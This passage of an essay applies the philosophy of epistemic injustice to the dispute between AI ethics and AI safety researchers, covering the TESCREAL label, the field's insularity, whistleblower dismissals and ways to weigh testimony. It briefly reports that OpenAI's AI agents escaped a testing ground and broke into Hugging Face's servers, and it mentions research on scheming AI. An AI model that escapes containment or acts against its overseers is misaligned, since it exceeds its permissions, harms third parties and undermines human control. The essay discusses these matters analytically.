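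This gives some support to the complaint about credibility excess, but not much to the idea that the field sides with AI ethics, since only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias. Answers to an open question about people's greatest worry are also weak evidence of how probable they think extinction is. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Someone can hold that view and still name misinformation as their main worry. In another survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), about 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not distinguish the public's fears from those of Hinton, who could hardly have misunderstood the research.

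### Who tells whom to step back

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had begun his essay expecting each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. From the safety side, he found little beyond an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons such as Hinton's. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever complain about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop talking about existential risk.

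Häggström collected no figures, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, and theirs fit his claim. They classed AI ethics papers as confronting the other field about four times as often as AI safety papers. However, that comparison rests on only 32 papers, and researchers can confront another field without asking it to be quiet.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected complaints from both sides and warned that the two camps are stereotypes. Their list partly supports Häggström. Safety researchers complain that critics call their concerns a fetish, a religion or fearmongering instead of answering them, and that colleagues punish people socially and professionally for raising such concerns in good faith. Ethics researchers complain that the safety side plays down the harms they study and disregards their expertise. They also say that people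 have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

The complaint about expertise comes closest on the list to a credibility deficit. It is hard to check because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, including one of the two for this complaint and the one for "pet issues". For the complaint about status, they cite a post by Steven Byrnes whose title calls the distraction argument a "thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics". Byrnes was questioning the motives behind an argument, which can be unfair to those who make it, but the title does not mention anyone's race or gender.

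The two sides therefore seem to complain of different treatment. Ethics researchers attack AI safety openly, while safety researchers ignore AI ethics, according to their critics. If so, Häggström's asymmetry is real but does little to answer the charge, because a credibility deficit does not require hostility. Marge Sherwood's future father-in-law, for example, may have meant well when he dismissed her. Safety researchers may never complain about work on bias because they respect it, or because they haven't read it. The side with less influence will also tend to sound angrier, since people who already have a minister's attention don't need to ask anyone else to step back.

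### The TESCREAL argument

Safety researchers also complain of being judged by who they are. They object mainly to "TESCREAL", an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities, and trace the movements back to Anglo-American eugenics.

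According to Häggström, Torres went further in a podcast interview, arguing that even safety researchers who call for a slowdown cannot be trusted, because AI safety shares these roots with the people who want to build AI as fast as possible. Torres said these researchers would join the race once they thought the technical problem was solved. Häggström rejects this argument but concedes that some signs support it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and went on racing.

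A person's background has some force as a predictor of behavior, because people with shared ideals often act alike, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. In the earlier numerical example, a speaker's word counted because she affirmed true claims four times as often as false ones. A fact about her background is evidence of unreliability only if it changes those rates, as a financial interest may. If an executive would call his product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, because this attracts investors, his saying so is not evidence that it is. Jecker and colleagues are therefore right to raise conflicts of interest, but what eugenicists believed a century ago has no such direct bearing on how often a computer scientist is right about AI.

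Gebru's treatment of Bengio shows how the argument can become circular. In a tweet quoted by People of Color in Tech (2023), she wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, because he was writing about "rogue AI" and citing Bostrom. If people count as members because they believe in the danger, their membership cannot be a reason to discount that belief. Bengio had also signed the letter defending Raji and Buolamwini against Amazon, so he is a poor example of someone indifferent to present harms. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of the bundle are unsure how far AI developers and researchers endorse it.

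Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of a "malicious cut" of the last fourteen words of Hinton's statement to Rolling Stone, in which he said that bias and discrimination need to be confronted urgently. Such a cut would mislead readers about whether Hinton takes those harms seriously, though it would not change his ranking of the dangers. But a shortened quotation does not establish malice, because Gebru and Torres may have thought that only the ranking mattered to their argument.

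### Ridicule of "doomers"

Critics often mock people who fear extinction. *Big bang, low bar* replies to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also quotes critics in the Washington Post who said that claims of existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research".

This mockery passes the testimony test because its targets have stated their views at length. It may also pass the deficit test, at least when a listener laughs at an expert without considering the argument, though disbelief alone would not be enough.

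The prejudice test is the main obstacle. A "doomer" is someone with a certain opinion, and contempt for an opinion is not prejudice about race, gender or any similar identity. On Fricker's broad definition it could be an incidental testimonial injustice, as when referees dismiss work because they dislike its research method. Remarks about rich white men come closer to meeting the test because they refer to social identity. If a listener rejects a warning because the speaker is a rich white man, and would have accepted it from a black woman with the same record, the listener has wronged the speaker. But the injustice would hardly be systematic in Fricker's sense, because being rich, white and male does not generally reduce people's credibility in the rest of their lives.

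Häggström's own explanations of why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk, which he calls speculative, raise the same problem. First, speakers who routinely joke about the Terminator films may come to believe that AI safety is silly. Second, safety researchers may have put people off by talking about generations thousands of years away. Third, he says that many ethics researchers, including Gebru and Torres, lean towards identity politics, and that this makes it hard for them to make sense of a danger that would kill privileged and marginalised people alike.

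The political explanation is open to much the same objection as the TESCREAL argument, since it explains an opinion by the speaker's ideological associates. It also seems doubtful, because plenty of people on the left have campaigned against nuclear weapons, which would not spare the privileged either. Häggström does at least argue that the risk is real before he speculates about why others deny it. Because the arguments he has seen from ethics researchers are weak, he infers that they have no good ones, and his main example is his debate with one of them, Virginia Dignum. A reader who gave Gebru's judgement less weight because of his explanation would be making the same mistake that safety researchers accuse her of.

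## How should researchers weigh testimony about AI risks?

Nobody can check every claim about AI first-hand, so researchers in both communities rely on other people's word. Whom they believe depends partly on the institutions they work in, and the AI safety community has built many of its own.

### How AI safety forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how AI safety researchers produce and spread ideas. According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, they looked at four kinds of activity: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. A student who worries about AI might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, find the forums and choose a career at an AI company. She then reads new safety papers on the same forums. People who followed such routes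 now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how outsiders think about AI. The study covers only AI safety, so it isn't evidence that AI ethics is more open.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes what the field gained and lost by leaving academia. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.) The field gained speed; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Non-profits gave researchers freedom from commercial pressure, and the web forum LessWrong gave them quick, detailed discussion. Separate institutions also gave researchers a place to pursue an unpopular idea. Until recently, most academics considered the field "very fringe",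 according to the AI professor David Krueger.

In exchange, AI safety lost outside scrutiny, variety in its research and some public trust. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers warned that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. Researchers who already expect rogue AI may read too much into what a model does.

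Insularity also affects who is heard. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet "a random person". The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people only after they have won existing members' trust, even if they already work in the field. People may prefer acquaintances because it saves time, without being prejudiced. But if most of their acquaintances come from similar backgrounds, people from other backgrounds have to work harder to be believed.

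### A report from data workers

An invented case helps to compare ways of handling testimony. A contractor in Nairobi employs data workers to rate a chatbot's answers. Several report that the chatbot encourages self-harm when users write in Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English. An engineer at the laboratory that built the chatbot runs his standard test of 10,000 prompts, finds nothing wrong and takes no further action. He hasn't noticed that none of the prompts are in Sheng. He may be prejudiced against poor Kenyan workers or may just trust his test.

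### Correcting one's own judgement

Fricker asks listeners to correct for their own prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that a good listener considers how his identity and the speaker's may be affecting his judgement, and raises his estimate of her credibility if he suspects that prejudice has lowered it. Sometimes familiarity corrects the prejudice without deliberate effort, as when he befriends someone whose accent once put him off. Even the best listeners correct for their prejudice only partly.

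The engineer could ask himself whether he would have filed away the same report from a colleague in California. If not, he should trust the workers more, but it is hard to know how much more. In the earlier numerical example, prejudice left a listener 27% confident in a claim when he should have been 50% confident. If that listener discovered his prejudice and overcorrected, assuming the speaker affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, he would end up 69% confident, almost as far from 50% as before. Checking how many of the workers' past reports turned out to be right would help the engineer judge how much to trust them.

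When a speaker struggles to explain an experience for which people lack shared concepts, Fricker wants the listener to give her more credibility to compensate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the listener should look for further evidence or, if there is no time, keep an open mind. The same advice suits the engineer, who can ask the workers for examples before deciding how far to trust them.

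Fricker's remedy doesn't help if the contractor never passes the report on. It also does little for an unprejudiced engineer who trusts his test too much. And a listener may be biased against a subject as well as a speaker. If the engineer thinks slang is trivial, he will neglect the report no matter who sends it.

### Changing institutions

In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) agrees that individual virtue matters but argues that the systems through which people gather and assess testimony must also be just. She recommends bringing diverse people and institutions together in inquiry, which fits her worry about advantaged groups whose members talk mostly to one another.

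Fricker's view differs in emphasis. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker herself argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest wrongful treatment. In the programme for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she credits Anderson with extending the idea of testimonial injustice from exchanges between people to social structures.

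The laboratory could let data workers report faults directly, pay them to write some of the test prompts, and require someone to investigate whenever a report contradicts a test. The laboratory might then discover the Sheng problem even if the engineer never examined his own attitudes. AI safety organisations could pay outside specialists to review their papers, or let people from other fields help decide on grants.

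Such reforms can fail if the newcomers have no power, as when a laboratory puts one data worker on a panel and ignores her. They also take time. If workers send 1,000 reports a month and 20 describe real faults, investigating all of them means checking 980 false alarms. Someone will have to choose which reports to pursue, and prejudice can again affect that choice.

Integration can also suppress new ideas. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, compared academics' suspicion of AI safety to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If safety researchers had needed those academics' approval, many might never have started. Anderson's proposal therefore seems safer for checking claims than for deciding who may investigate them.

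### Deferring to affected groups

Epistemic deference means giving extra weight to someone's judgement because she belongs to an affected or marginalised group. The case for it is that people who live with a harm often notice things that others miss. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts this but thinks deference often rewards the wrong people. A journalist offered him a story because he is black and she felt she had no idea what that was like. But he was a professor, and he had never lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind either. He writes that if he had grown up in one, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

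Táíwò argues that people who reach influential "rooms", such as newsrooms and conference rooms, usually got there through advantages that the rest of their group lack. His parents came to the United States from Nigeria as skilled workers. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Deferring to the few who reach these rooms can give them control of the whole group's agenda, which he calls "elite capture". He concedes that the person in the room may still know more than anyone else there, so deferring to them can improve on what came before.

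His objection applies to disputes about AI because a well-known critic at an American university may have experienced racism and still know little about a contractor in Nairobi. The laboratory might ask a Kenyan engineer at its headquarters to speak for the data workers, although she has never done their job and doesn't know Sheng. It would do better to ask the workers, who know what the chatbot wrote and how a Sheng speaker would understand it. But even they probably don't know how many users see such answers, or what in the chatbot's training caused them.

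Táíwò recommends building new rooms instead of deferring, citing the example of Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a doctored report that left out two contaminated samples. The official who oversaw the switch was African-American, like many of the residents, but this shared identity did not protect them.

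The residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report fraudulent. They still had to campaign for years to get the pipes replaced. The data workers could similarly take their examples to independent researchers. Those researchers would need to take them seriously enough to run a test, but nobody would have to accept their conclusion in advance.

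### Judging claims without knowing the speaker

Another approach is to hide who is speaking. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a paper can't mark the author down for her race or gender unless he guesses her identity. In AI, though, reviewers often know already. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference takes place.

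Anonymity also hides legitimate evidence. The value of an eyewitness report depends on the witness, unlike a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote it. If the laboratory removes names and locations from the data workers' reports, the engineer can't hold their nationality against them, but he also can't see that they use Sheng every day. The laboratory could mention their use of Sheng and still remove names and locations, but in this case that detail would reveal where the workers live.

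Anonymity also doesn't affect which questions people ask. Reviewers could judge every paper on the chatbot's safety fairly even if nobody had tested it in Sheng. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, says that studying models' inner workings is fashionable partly because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers prefer it. If he is right, reviewers who don't know the authors' names will still read mostly papers on topics that funders favor.

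### Protecting people who bring unwelcome warnings

People also need to be able to give a warning without losing their job or funding, which can be a threat even where no identity prejudice is involved. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", which criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. Cremer wrote afterwards that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some readers accused them of lacking rigour and having bad intentions. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders in effective altruism.

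Cremer's complaint partly meets the deficit test, because she compared the paper's treatment with that of more orthodox work, which she said had been accepted with almost no peer-reviewed support. But she thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, which suggests that reviewers were acting out of loyalty to the movement rather than contempt for the authors' race or gender. This is Cremer's account, and she said she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he would be glad to fund in-depth criticism. Still, scholars who expect to lose funding may keep quiet even if no funder would have punished them.

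OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to judge. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that OpenAI disclosed that July that its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details.

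Of the other two, Mikita Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Jasmine Wang says it fired her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. They say she later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

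OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Its internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations on safety. Without details of the violations, outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

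Neither account mentions race or gender. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for working closely with outsiders or speaking up, not because it disbelieved them. The company says it lost trust in them, but this refers to keeping information confidential, not to their judgement about AI. As with Gebru's exit from Google, the alleged wrong could be serious without being testimonial injustice.

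Protecting people who give warnings can also shield misconduct, since an employee who leaks private data may say she was raising a safety concern. Clear rules make it easier to tell warnings from misconduct. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to say exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Nairobi contractor could likewise promise not to drop workers who report faults, and let them show examples to an independent evaluator after removing users' personal details. The engineer might still not believe the workers, even with these protections.

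### Testing claims and agreeing across the divide

The engineer could settle much of the matter by asking the workers to write 500 prompts in Sheng and having Sheng speakers grade the chatbot's answers. Bristow and colleagues likewise recommend testing contested claims, where possible, in disputes between AI ethics and AI safety. Their examples are studies of whether the two fields compete for attention, measurements of how much AI increases the risk of bioterrorism, and adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to find testable assumptions that divide them.

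Bristow and colleagues think the divide comes partly from disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in now provide evidence on part of that question, and researchers from both communities could examine it. But no test yet shows how likely such a failure is to end in extinction. The two communities also have different values, so they could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to work on. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

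Some of the other proposals don't require the two communities to agree on priorities. A government could make different departments responsible for different AI risks, or hold public assemblies so that neither community decides for everyone. Researchers can also campaign together for shared aims, such as legal protection for independent evaluators. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject the idea of bridging the divide. Others in AI ethics would cooperate if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

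Finally, Bristow and colleagues urge researchers to be "surprising validators", people who openly admit when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. An ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss harms short of extinction. Such statements are good evidence because the speaker had reasons not to make them. They also encourage people who keep quiet because they think nobody around them agrees. Many effective altruists privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for their paper, and some asked for their agreement to be kept secret.

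But an endorsement from someone like Bengio can leave a credibility deficit in place. If safety researchers accept a finding about discrimination only after he endorses it, they are still giving too little weight to the women who made it. He can reduce that risk by explaining why their evidence persuaded him and referring further questions to them.
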